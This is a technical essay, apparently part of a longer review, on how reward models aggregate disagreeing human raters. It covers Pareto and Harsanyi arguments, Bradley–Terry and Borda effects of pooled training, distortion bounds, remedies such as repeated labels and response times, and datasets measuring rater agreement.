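*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gives a reason to honour agreement even when it exists only because the parties expect different consequences. Two countries, for example, might be deciding whether to share a powerful AI system or race to build their own, and a policy that looks better to both makes sharing more likely. This is a good argument when the system needs everyone's consent, but it is much weaker for hired raters, whose role is to help the developer judge what would be good for users.

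### Raters who give a range of probabilities

Few raters could honestly put the chance of result a at exactly 90%. Suppose each rater instead has a range of probabilities, and ranks one act above another only when every probability in the range supports that ranking. An aggregate that also uses a range of probabilities can leave acts unranked, so you might expect it to accommodate every rater.

A reward model can respect raters' unanimity and give every rater a positive weight only if their probability ranges overlap. According to a 2016 theorem by Danan, Gajdos, Hill and Tallon, if the aggregate prefers whatever all raters prefer, its utility is a weighted sum of theirs and its probability range lies inside the range of every rater with a positive weight. If rater 1 puts the chance of result a between 60% and 95%, rater 2 puts it between 10% and 70%, and both have positive weights, the aggregate's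 range must lie between 60% and 70%. If the ranges are 80% to 95% and 5% to 20%, one rater must have a weight of zero. The theorem assumes that for each rater there are two outcomes between which only that rater has a preference.

Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, allows some probabilities to be more plausible than others. Each rater assigns every probability distribution p a number c(p), which is zero for the most plausible distributions and higher for the rest. The rater finds act f at least as good as act g when

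$$\mathbb{E}_p[u(f)] + c(p) \ge \mathbb{E}_p[u(g)] \quad \text{for every } p.$$

A less plausible distribution therefore has to favour g by a larger margin before it can block the ranking.

Even with this flexibility, at least one rater must get zero weight unless all the raters have a most plausible distribution in common. Nakamura proves that Pareto preference requires the aggregate's c₀(p) to be at least wᵢcᵢ(p) for every rater i and every p. Since c₀ must be zero at some p, cᵢ must also be zero at that p for every rater with a positive weight, which means those raters all have p as a most plausible distribution. If rater 1's only best guess is 70% and rater 2's is 71%, one of them gets no weight, even if both find 70.5% almost as plausible.

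I would be wrong to read this as a reason to exclude raters whose estimates differ by a percentage point.

Nakamura's result is better understood as showing how demanding full Pareto preference is, because that condition applies to spurious agreements as well as genuine ones. For plain ranges, the 2016 paper avoids the problem by applying unanimity only to acts whose outcomes everyone ranks the same way. Nakamura leaves open whether some reasonable restriction would also work when plausibility comes in degrees.

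### Using the system's own forecasts

Pitis suggests applying one set of probabilities, such as the system's own, to everybody. The developer works out what each rater *would* prefer with those beliefs and aggregates these "ideal" preferences instead of the ones the raters express. Everyone then has the same beliefs, so Harsanyi's theorem applies again. (Pitis raises the possibility of a similar fix for differing discount factors.)

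With equal weights, this approach chooses B in the back-pain case whatever the system forecasts. With weights of 4 to 1 in favour of rater 1, it chooses A if the system puts the probability of result a above 83%.

The main argument for overriding unanimity here is that the system may predict consequences better than the raters do. Pitis objects to bargaining solutions like Critch and Russell's because a bet between two badly informed people can leave them worse off than a decision by someone who knows the answer. A model trained on the clinical literature, for example, may well predict the effects of exercise better than either rater.

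But the raters sometimes have information that the system lacks, and the urn example shows how much an observer can learn from their beliefs. A sensible version would therefore use their forecasts as evidence when forming the system's own. Even then, the developer loses a safeguard. If the system wrongly forecasts that a response is safe, it can rank that response highly even when every rater wants to avoid harm and correctly expects the response to cause it. Pitis leaves the details to future work. This approach seems reasonable only where the developer has tested the system's forecasts against actual outcomes.

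It also requires separating facts from values, which is hard. *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* points out that people think a hole in the ozone layer is bad because of what they believe it will do. Similarly, rater 1 may value a quick return to work only because they believe people lose their jobs over long absences. If the developer treats "back at work" as a final outcome, that belief becomes part of the rater's utility, where the system's forecasts can't correct it.

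### What to ask the raters

These approaches need different information, so a developer has to choose between them before collecting ratings. The last column assumes equal weights for any approach that doesn't specify them.

| Approach | Instructions to raters | Advice chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Respect every unanimous vote | Say which response is better | A |
| Average beliefs and values separately | Estimate how likely each result is, then rate each result as if it had happened | B |
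| Shift weights towards better forecasters | Read the other raters' forecasts, say which response is better, and predict things the system will later observe | A |
| Use ranges of probabilities | Give a best guess and a range for each result, then rate the results | A, whichever rater the aggregate ignores |
| Use the system's forecasts | Rate each result as if it had happened | B |

Asking raters only which response they prefer is by far the easiest method. *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* describes an insurer who consults a panel of experts but doesn't know how to elicit their probabilities, and so must use their preferences. An insurer who can elicit both probabilities and utilities can combine the two separately, but eliciting them takes more skill and more of the experts' time. For open-ended medical questions, someone would also have to list the possible results before the raters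 could judge them.

The developer can't recover this information from the votes. Dietrich notes that even a person's complete preferences don't determine their beliefs unless we assume that an outcome has the same value in every state.

An easier option is to keep the usual comparison and, on prompts where the consequences matter, also ask raters what they expect to happen if the user follows the advice. If one rater expects the patient to be back at work soon and another expects the patient to be off for months, the developer can set their agreement aside for closer review without asking anyone for a probability. Showing raters one another's answers before they vote again would also help in cases like the urn, where each person knows something the other doesn't.

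## Whether pairwise ratings reveal the utilities a weighted sum needs

Suppose the raters agree about what each response will lead to, so none of their agreements are spurious. A developer still can't observe the unanimity over lotteries from which Harsanyi's theorem derives a weighted sum, because raters compare only finished responses. A defender of the weighted sum can reply that raters would have preferences over lotteries if anyone asked, but a critic can answer that the labels fit many other rewards equally well.

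### What comparisons leave open

Pareto over responses allows the reward to be any function of the raters' utilities that rises whenever all of them rise, such as the sum, the minimum, the sum of cubes or (for positive utilities) the product. If every rater prefers y to y′, any such function gives y the higher reward. A developer who checks unanimity only on pairs of responses can't rule out any of these functions.

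Comparisons also reveal very little about the utilities themselves. We can set Ada's utility to 1 for the long necklace answer and 0 for a refusal. If she always picks the response she prefers, her comparisons show only that her utility for the short answer is some number a between 0 and 1. If we set Ben's utility to 1 for the short answer and 0 for a refusal, his utility for the long answer is likewise some number b between 0 and 1. With equal weights, the long answer totals 1 + b and the short one 1 + a, so the winner depends on whether a or b is larger. The values of 0.7 and 0.5 used so far come from the gambles Ada and Ben would accept, and no number of error-free comparisons among these responses would reveal them.

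### Utilities from noise and utilities from risk

The Bradley–Terry model uses raters' inconsistency to turn comparisons into numerical utilities. If a rater picks y over y′ with probability p, the model sets the gap in utility to ln(p/(1 − p)). The gap therefore measures how consistently the rater chooses, rather than the attitudes to risk that Harsanyi's utilities measure.

The two scales would match if each rater's choices came from adding the same amount of noise to their von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities in every comparison, but that is often implausible. Suppose Ada compares two copies of an answer, one with a typo, and picks the corrected copy 99% of the time, which gives a Bradley–Terry gap of 4.6. She also compares two long answers about a medical problem and picks the better one only 60% of the time because the difference is hard to see, which gives a gap of 0.4. Yet she might accept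 the typo to avoid even a small chance of getting the worse medical answer. A reward built from her Bradley–Terry utilities would treat the typo as about eleven times as important as the difference between the medical answers.

Noise also affects how much each rater counts. Suppose Ada and Ben have opposite preferences and would accept the same risks to get their favourites, but Ada reads carefully and picks her favourite 95% of the time, while Ben is tired and picks his 73% of the time. Their Bradley–Terry utility gaps are then about 3 and 1, so a sum with equal weights ranks Ada's favourite higher. This is still a weighted sum of their preferences, and Harsanyi's theorem allows any positive weights, but here the weights depend on how attentive the raters are.

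In most of the literature on pooled ratings, the goal is to estimate the average of raters' Bradley–Terry utilities, but even that is hard to do.

### Pooled training ranks responses by Borda score

Let P(y ≻ z) be the probability that a random rater prefers y to z, and let D be the distribution from which the developer draws responses to compare. Suppose the developer has unlimited comparisons and can give every response its own reward. Training on the pooled labels then minimises

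$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y,z\sim D}\big[P(y\succ z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)\big].$$

Setting the derivative with respect to r(y) to zero gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[P(y\succ z)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the Borda score of y. The left-hand side is the win rate that the fitted rewards predict for y against a random alternative, and it is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response. So one response gets a higher reward than another exactly when its Borda score is higher.

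Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves the result for reward models trained on data with "hidden context", which is anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model. One example is the rater's identity. Another is whether the rater was told to judge helpfulness or harmlessness, since some datasets mix the two kinds of label.

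This kind of training respects Pareto over responses. If every rater's utility is higher for y than for y′, each rater is more likely to pick y than y′ against any given alternative, so y has the higher Borda score. (A reward model that can't score each response separately may lose this guarantee.)

It doesn't respect unanimity about lotteries, even if the raters' Bradley–Terry utilities are also their von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. The earlier example of specialised and bland answers, which showed this fault in maximal lotteries, shows it here too. Suppose there are three equally common types of rater, and each of three specialised answers is worth 6 to a different type and 0 to the others, while the bland answer is worth 1.5 to everyone. The bland answer beats any specialised one in 55% of comparisons, so it gets the highest reward, but picking a specialised answer at random gives every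 rater an expected utility of 2 rather than 1.5.

The ranking also depends on which responses the developer happens to compare. In an example from Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, two equally common types of rater have these utilities:

| | Type A | Type B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| y2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| y3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

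If y3 makes up 2% of the candidates and y1 and y2 split the rest evenly, pooled training ranks y2 first. If y3 makes up 4%, it ranks y1 first. It also ranks y1 first when all three are equally common, but doubling the noise in every rater's choices then makes it rank y2 first. None of these changes affects the average utilities.

To see how often this could matter, Shirali and colleagues estimated utilities for groups of respondents from their answers to 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each option appears in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions, and the top option for 136. This is decent evidence that the problem occurs outside contrived examples. But the surveys didn't ask people to compare chatbot responses, and the estimates ignore disagreement within each group.

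### A minority with strong preferences

Suppose 70% of raters prefer y to y′ by 1, and the other 30% prefer y′ to y by 5. The pooled win rate for y is

$$0.7\,\sigma(1)+0.3\,\sigma(-5)\approx 0.7\times 0.731+0.3\times 0.007\approx 0.514.$$

Pooled training therefore gives y the higher reward, by ln(0.514/0.486), or about 0.055. But y's average utility is 0.8 lower, since 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8.

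Making the minority's preference stronger wouldn't change which response wins. The 30% already choose y′ more than 99% of the time, and even if they always chose it, y would still win 51.2% of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues point out that pooled training can therefore favor a response whose average utility is arbitrarily far below the alternative's.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe how this could happen. A company trains a chatbot to help students with college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, which is financial aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less often, which makes its answers slightly better for most users and much worse for the students who need the grant.

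Aouad and colleagues also show how pooled training weights different raters, assuming that utilities are linear in shared features and that feature differences between compared responses follow a normal distribution. The learned reward is then proportional to a weighted average of the raters' utilities, with each rater weighted by the average variance of their choices. That variance is 0.25 for a rater who is equally likely to pick either response, but less than 0.01 for one who picks the same response more than 99% of the time. Under these assumptions, pooled training produces the kind of reward Harsanyi's theorem describes, with a positive weight for every rater, but it gives the least weight to the raters with the most decided preferences.

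Whether this is a fault depends on why those raters are so consistent, which can't be determined from the labels. If the 30% care five times as much as the 70%, pooled training gives them too little weight. If they are just more careful readers, a plain average of Bradley–Terry utilities gives them too much weight, and pooled training partly corrects for that by discounting them.

### Why more comparisons don't help

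A better algorithm could not reliably recover the average utility from the same data. Suppose every rater in a second population prefers y by 0.055. The win rate for y is again 51.4%, and if each rater labels one pair, the data look exactly like data from the 70/30 population. Yet the average utility favours y in this population and y′ in the 70/30 one. An algorithm given only the labels must rank y and y′ the same way for both populations, so it gets one of them wrong.

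Pairwise win rates don't reveal the average utility gap because the link function, which turns utility gaps into choice probabilities, is curved. If the probability of choosing y over y′ were ½ + c(u(y) − u(y′)) for some constant c, the win rate would be ½ plus c times the average gap, and the developer could calculate the average from the data. With the logistic function, widening a gap from 1 to 2 changes a rater's choice probability by 15 percentage points, while widening it from 5 to 6 changes it by less than half a point. Halpern and colleagues note that the average can't be identified with any nonlinear link function.

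Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ordinary least-squares regression would recover the average if raters reported their utilities as numbers. This avoids the curve, but the developer must assume that Ada and Ben mean the same thing by a score of 7.

Shirali and colleagues argue for weighted sums from the limits of comparison data. Even exact choice probabilities for each type of rater determine that type's utilities only up to an additive constant. A rule for combining the types' utilities should therefore rank responses the same way whichever constants the developer picks. They prove that, under mild conditions, any such rule that computes a response's reward from the types' utilities for that response must be a weighted sum plus a constant. This excludes using the minimum or product of those utilities as the reward.

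The argument is attractive because it needs neither lotteries nor unanimity. But it takes as given a unit for each rater's utility that comes from the noise. If the ranking also had to stay the same when someone multiplied Ada's utilities by ten, an equal-weight sum would fail too, as the necklace example showed. So the argument is a good reason to prefer a sum to a minimum only if one already accepts noise as a measure of how much people care.

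### How much welfare pooled training can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the loss with a ratio called distortion. It is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the trained policy, for the population of raters that makes this ratio largest. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 3 means that raters may get only a third of the average utility that was possible.

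They put all utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that a rater chooses y over y′ with probability σ(η(u(y) − u(y′))). The same η applies to everyone, and a higher value means less noise. With unlimited data, one comparison per rater, many possible responses and no KL penalty, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}.$$

For pooled Bradley–Terry training, they prove that the distortion is at most the square of this number.

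| η | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible rule | Upper bound for pooled training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

For large η, the worst case for pooled training lies somewhere between about η and η²/4. Nash learning achieves the best possible figure.

The lower limit comes from a population whose ratings don't reveal which response is best. Let η = 5, and suppose 2.5% of raters value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0. The rest value the special response at 0 and everything else at 0.01. When the special response is compared with another, the small group almost always picks it, while the large group picks the other response only slightly more than half the time. These effects cancel, so every pair of responses splits the raters 50/50. No rule can identify the special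 response from these ratings, and with many responses a guess will almost always miss it. The special response has an average utility of about 0.025 and the others about 0.01, which gives the ratio of 2.53.

The KL penalty can make distortion much worse. Gölz and colleagues construct cases where the distortion of standard training grows exponentially with η. In their example, almost all comparisons involve a response that the base model hardly ever gives, so the learned rewards mostly reflect how well the other responses do against that one. The penalty prevents the policy from giving that response often, so its output depends on the relative rewards of the others, which are badly wrong.

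Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the responses raters compare and those the base model produces. Without the mismatch, standard training with a cap on rewards gets within a constant factor of the best possible distortion. A developer can therefore avoid the worst losses by having raters compare responses sampled from the base model.

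Distortion is a ratio, so it depends on where zero is on each rater's utility scale. On this scale with η = 5, the majority in the 70/30 population could value y at 0.2 and y′ at 0, while the minority values y at 0 and y′ at 1. The averages are then 0.14 for y and 0.3 for y′, and choosing y gives a ratio of 2.1. If the majority instead values y at 1 and y′ at 0.8, every rater's gap and all the labels stay the same, but the averages are 0.7 and 0.86 and the ratio is 1.2. The bounds are useful for comparing training methods, but they don't show how much a typical group of users loses.

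### Remedies and what they assume

The table compares the two populations with the same win rate. The last two rows show how a little more information could distinguish them. The decision times come from a model described below and are in that model's units.

| | 70% prefer y by 1, 30% prefer y′ by 5 | Everyone prefers y by 0.055 |
|---|---|---|
| Average utility of y minus that of y′ | −0.8 | 0.055 |
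| y wins a comparison | 51.4% | 51.4% |
| One rater, asked twice, picks y both times | 37.4% | 26.4% |
| Mean decision time | 0.19 | 0.25 |

Aouad and colleagues' sign estimator needs no new data. It replaces the usual training loss with one that counts only how many labels the reward predicts correctly, so training pushes the reward to match the majority on each pair. This recovers the ranking by average utility if individual utility gaps are spread symmetrically around the average gap. When the average gap is zero, symmetry makes the win rate one half, and raising the average raises the win rate.

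In tests on simulated personas based on real people, without symmetry imposed, the sign estimator disagreed with the population's average preferences on 8% of pairs, compared with 12% for standard training. But the 70/30 population isn't symmetric, so the sign estimator also picks y for it. It can't detect a small group with strong preferences because it uses only which side has more votes.

#### More labels from each rater

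Two labels from the same person show whether disagreement is stable. In the 70/30 population, a rater who picks y once probably belongs to the majority and is likely to pick it again. Shirali and colleagues use such pairs of labels to estimate how much utility gaps vary between raters, then use that estimate to correct the training loss. Raters can stay anonymous as long as the developer knows which labels came from the same person.

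The correction is an approximation that works best when disagreement is mild. For the 70/30 population, it fits the data equally well with an average gap of about −2.0, 0.1 or 1.9, but the true value is −0.8. It also assumes that a rater's errors are independent, which won't hold if raters remember their first answer when they are asked the same question again.

Halpern and colleagues report results by Keertana Chidambaram, Luise Ge and their respective colleagues for utilities that are linear in known features. A developer who collects one comparison per rater can't distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing views. Under mild structural conditions, a second comparison from each rater is in principle enough to identify the full distribution of rater types, so the developer could maximise a sum, a product or any other aggregate of their utilities.

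The survey also covers work by Yeshwanth Cherapanamjeri and colleagues on asking raters to pick the best of three responses. Under suitable conditions, these choices identify the distribution almost completely. Each choice links two comparisons by the same person, since the winner must beat both of the others.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) adds that a forced choice between two responses can hide judgements that aren't binary. A 50/50 split could come from two opposed camps or from raters who would have called a tie.

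#### Labels from every type of rater

If the developer can get a label from every type of rater on every pair, unanimous votes alone reveal the sum of utilities. Let dᵢ be type i's utility for y minus its utility for y′. If the types' errors are independent, then

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{all choose } y)}{\Pr(\text{all choose } y')}=\prod_i\frac{\sigma(d_i)}{\sigma(-d_i)}=e^{\,d_1+\dots+d_n}.$$

Shirali and colleagues use this to train a policy whose ranking matches the equal-weight sum. In a test with three types of simulated raters who preferred different text lengths, a reward model trained this way agreed with the average utility on 93.9% of pairs, compared with 89.6% for standard training.

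The method wastes most of the data. In a panel of ten with the same proportions as the 70/30 population, unanimous votes for y′ are about 3,000 times as common as unanimous votes for y. This correctly favours y′, but unanimous votes for y′ still occur only about once in 10,000 panels. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any method that trains the policy directly on such labels and reliably finds the right policy has to discard every vote that isn't unanimous. Fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results uses all the labels, but requires training and storing more models.

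#### Response times

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use how long each rater takes to choose. They assume the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which the rater's evidence follows a random walk that starts at zero and drifts towards the better response at a speed v equal to the utility gap. The rater chooses when the walk reaches b or −b, so a strong preference usually leads to a fast choice.

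In this model, a rater chooses y with probability σ(2bv), which is the Bradley–Terry formula. Choices therefore reveal only the product of b, the rater's caution, and v, the strength of the preference. A cautious rater with a weak preference can choose y with the same probability as a hasty rater with a strong one, but takes longer. Echenique and colleagues code the choices as 1 and −1 and derive a weight for each response time, so that the weighted average of the choices equals the average utility gap. This works for any mix of raters, even if each makes only one anonymous choice. They estimate b from the same response times.

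The main assumption is that all raters have the same b. If some raters are more cautious than others, their caution can look like weak preferences. Reading time also complicates the method, since responses differ in length and a slow choice may only mean a slow reader. The paper's appendix discusses adjustments for both problems.

The real-world test used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money now and 10 units later. The estimated preferences had a cosine similarity (where 1 is a perfect match in direction) of about 0.998 with the average of the individual estimates, compared with about 0.993 for standard training. This is a small gain over an already close baseline, and these choices take much less reading than chatbot responses. But recording response times takes almost no effort, so it seems worth doing.

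### Asking raters about gambles

These remedies infer utilities from how people make comparisons, rather than from the risks they would accept. To get the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem, a developer would have to ask about lotteries, such as the gambles between the long answer and a refusal that set Ada's utility for the short answer. Her choices may still be noisy, but the noise would no longer set the scale of her utilities, because the developer would look for the gamble she picks over the short answer half the time.

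A developer can also test the unanimity premise without measuring anyone's utilities. In the earlier necklace example, a reward that ranked the middling answer first satisfied Pareto over responses, even though Ada and Ben both preferred a coin flip between the long and short answers. Asking each of them one question, whether they prefer the flip or the middling answer, would reveal that shared preference. Such questions are most useful where two candidate rewards, such as a sum and a minimum, rank a lottery differently.

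The raters' answers would need careful interpretation. A rater who hears "half the time" may imagine many users getting different answers rather than one uncertain answer, and fairness between users may then affect the choice. Some raters may also violate the independence axiom, and then no utility function represents their choices among gambles. Even perfect answers from the raters would not determine the weights in the sum.

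## How often raters agree and what their disagreements are about

The unanimity premise restricts a reward only where raters agree. If they agree about almost nothing, a developer can accept the premise and still rank most responses in any order. But if most of their apparent disagreement is carelessness, they really agree about most responses, so the premise determines most of the ranking and the choice of weights has little effect.

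Finding out which is closer to the truth requires a dataset that has several people rate the same responses and keeps each person's label. Few datasets do both. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links every rating to one of 1,500 participants and that person's profile, and it covers controversial topics where people are likely to disagree. But Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, points out that each conversation has only one participant, so PRISM can't show whether two people agree about the same response.

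Some datasets have several raters per item. Zhang and colleagues released the individual labels for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, each with over 10,000 pairs of responses. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had every rater judge the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. *SocialArena* (2026) tests the social intelligence of language models, and *PrivacyAlign* (2026) compares how AI agents handle private information.

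| Dataset | Raters per item | Agreement | Check for noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | two crowd workers and two screened experts | all four give the same label on 21% of pairs | researchers sorted likely causes by hand |
| HelpSteer2 | three to five annotators | clear disagreement on 24% of pairs | researchers sorted likely causes by hand |
| DICES | 104 people in the US | 60% of ratings are "safe", 33% "unsafe", 6% "unsure" | 19 further raters excluded for poor-quality work, such as rushing |
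| *SocialArena* | three annotators, four possible labels | all agree on 39%, two agree on 53%, none on 8% | random guessing would give 6%, 56% and 38% |
| *PrivacyAlign* | 2.6 annotators on average | two raters agree 78% of the time | Cohen's kappa of 0.61 |

Cohen's kappa rescales agreement so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The checks for the last two datasets show only that at least some raters weren't guessing.

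The 21% figure for MultiPref follows from Jha's results. On 27.6% of pairs, the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers, and the two groups gave the same label on 76.4% of those pairs. Zhang and colleagues count only 39% of pairs as diverging, because they require raters to favour different responses and at least one of them to have more than a slight preference. On the remaining 40% or so, some raters called a tie or the opposing preferences were all slight.

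How often the unanimity premise applies depends a lot on how you treat ties. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people comparing research ideas gave the same verdict 44% of the time and opposite verdicts only 10% of the time. In the other 46%, one had a preference and the other called a tie. If a tie means indifference, strong Pareto requires the aggregate to side with the person who has a preference, so unanimity constrains the ranking in 90% of these comparisons. If a tie means the person couldn't compare the two ideas, unanimity constrains the ranking only in the 44% where they gave the same verdict.

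### Adding raters

If each of ten raters independently prefers y to y′ with probability 0.8, all ten prefer y with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

| Raters | Each chooses y 80% of the time | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 86% | 97% |
| 10 | 11% | 60% | 90% |
| 100 | almost never | 0.6% | 37% |

Independence is only a benchmark, because some pairs are much easier to judge than others. Suppose each rater chooses y with probability 0.99 on half of the pairs and 0.61 on the other half. The average is still 0.8, but ten raters all choose y 46% of the time. Shared training or background can also make raters agree more often than the formula predicts. You therefore can't extrapolate agreement rates from three raters to a hundred without knowing how much the pairs vary.

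The Community Alignment dataset lets researchers measure agreement in larger groups directly. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, collected choices from 3,603 people in five countries, with at least ten people on each of 2,582 prompts. Each person picked the best of four responses, so a unanimous choice would show agreement on three pairs, the chosen response against each of the others.

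But agreement depends on the responses as well as on the people. When the researchers sampled four responses in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included one that leaned towards traditional values, compared with 60% when they prompted the model for responses with diverse values. Community Alignment uses the second method, so its raters may well disagree more often than raters of ordinary training data. High agreement in an ordinary dataset may only mean that the responses included nothing people would disagree about.

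A reward can't always follow every majority of, say, 95%, so the unanimity premise can't simply be relaxed to that threshold when the pool of raters is large. For example, 20 responses could be arranged in a circle, with each of 20 raters starting at a different response and ranking the rest in clockwise order. Every response then beats the next one by 19 votes to 1, all the way round, and no reward can follow all of those majorities. Unanimous preferences can't form such a cycle if each rater's own preferences are transitive.

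The original premise still has content when agreement on pairs is rare, because it also covers lotteries, such as the coin flip that Ada and Ben both preferred to the middling necklace answer. None of these datasets records raters' preferences about lotteries.

### How much of the disagreement is noise

*CleanRM* (2026) treats disagreement as noise around one true preference. It accepts that two responses can both be reasonable when one is more practical and the other more empathetic, but models the varied feedback on such pairs as a higher rate of noise. If there were one true preference, all raters would share one utility function, and any weighted sum with positive weights would rank responses the same way.

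Asking the same person twice is the most direct test of a rater's consistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and favoured the same response 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called their preferred response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

Suppose each person has a stable favourite and picks it with probability p each time. Two picks by the same person match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.68 when p is 0.8. At that value of p, ten people who share a favourite would all vote for it only 11% of the time. The sample is small, and a switch to "about the same" counts as a mismatch, so this estimate may exaggerate the noise. Still, a split vote is weak evidence that people want different things.

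The same calculation weakens the evidence for a difference between experts and crowd workers. Jha finds that on MultiPref pairs where the two experts agree with each other and the two crowd workers do too, the groups favour opposite responses 9.2% of the time. But if all four raters had the same favourite and each independently picked it with probability 0.8, the groups would still favour opposite responses on 11% of such pairs (ignoring ties).

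Noise could also explain the main result of *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026). For each of 107 prompts, three Malaysian participants judged whether each of three responses was acceptable. On 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two responses, which the researchers take as a sign that several answers are valid under different cultural or historical frames. But participants accepted 65% of all responses, and accepting responses at random at that rate would have produced a figure of 80%. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that several answers can be valid. For example, Malaysia's independence could date from 1957 or 1963, depending on whether you mean the Federation of Malaya or the larger country formed later.

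There is also evidence of disagreement that isn't noise. *PluriHarms* (2026) collected harm ratings from 100 people on 150 prompts and found that raters' traits, such as education and experience of toxic content, helped explain who disagreed about what. Random errors wouldn't follow such a pattern. The prompts were deliberately chosen to cover contested cases, though, so the dataset can't show how common such disagreement is.

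*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* finds a good deal of inconsistency in the same data. When one person rated two differently worded prompts with the same meaning, the ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 17% of cases. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts, because those raters tended to see less harm. So averaging more labels needn't cancel the noise. (Some of this pattern may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.)

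Noise and lasting differences are probably both common, but these studies don't show how much of the disagreement each explains. To estimate that, researchers would need to have several people judge the same pairs twice, then compare how often people agree with themselves and with one another.

### What raters disagree about

Zhang and colleagues sorted the causes of disagreement by hand, allowing several causes per pair of responses. Length was a factor in 38% of the diverging pairs they coded from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. The corresponding figures were 20% and 32% for formatting, 20% and 22% for an unclear task, and 14% and 24% for errors in the responses. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than mistakes by raters.

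This is plausible, but they inferred the causes from the responses without asking the raters. If one response is much longer than the other, a careless click can look like a preference about length. Two of their categories also fit more than one explanation. Raters might disagree about a response with an error because one of them missed it, or because they all saw it and some cared less about it.

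*Beyond Consensus* (2026) groups the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the raters. Knowing how the raters differ from one another is more useful for assessing the unanimity premise.

| Source | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Ada likes a 356-word answer and Ben a 53-word one | the disagreement remains when raters expect the same consequences |
| Beliefs | two clinicians expect a blunt reply to affect a patient differently | asking each for a forecast |
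| Reading of the task | told to act as a database server, one response describes itself and another shows a command prompt | asking what each rater took the request to mean |
| Error | one person scores the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 | asking the same person again |

Repeated ratings can separate unstable answers from stable ones, but they can't show whether raters read the task differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* notes that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass any test of consistency. Written reasons can help reveal these differences, and the Community Alignment dataset includes them for 44% of its comparisons.

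None of these datasets separates values from beliefs about consequences. DICES comes closest, since its raters judged whether a conversation could facilitate serious harm and, separately, whether it contained misinformation. But they didn't rate how bad the harm would be or how likely it was. DICES also counts a conversation as unsafe if the rater objects on any of 16 questions, so two raters who agree that it is unsafe may have entirely different objections.

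Written reasons often mix the two as well. One person in Community Alignment preferred a response for its measured advice, which is a taste for a certain tone, and for recognising that children develop at their own pace, which is a belief about children. The research literature is no clearer. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) found that 79% of the papers it surveyed never define or describe "values".

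Expert raters also disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 AI responses to mental-health prompts. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the responses rather than the raters, was between 0.09 and 0.30. The psychiatrists disagreed most on suicide and self-harm. In interviews, they differed on whether to put safety, keeping the patient engaged or cultural context first.

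These low figures don't necessarily mean that the psychiatrists would choose different responses. Some consistently scored lower than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, but a strict scorer can rank responses in the same order as a lenient one. When they do disagree, the cause is hard to identify. A psychiatrist who marks down a gentle reply to a suicidal user may care more about safety than engagement, or may expect gentleness to delay treatment. Nobody can tell how many unanimous votes are spurious, as in the back-pain example, until someone collects raters' forecasts of the responses' effects along with their ratings.

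### How developers create unanimity

Developers often remove disagreement before they train a reward model. Taking the majority label on each pair preserves any real unanimity, but it makes every other pair look unanimous too, so a vote of 6 to 5 counts as much as one of 11 to 0. Halpern and colleagues note that using majority labels also changes the voting rule from one like Borda to Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win.

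Sometimes no reward can satisfy all the majority labels, because they can form a cycle like the one among the budget proposals. This can happen even when the raters are not unanimous about any pair, in which case Pareto over responses would allow any reward.

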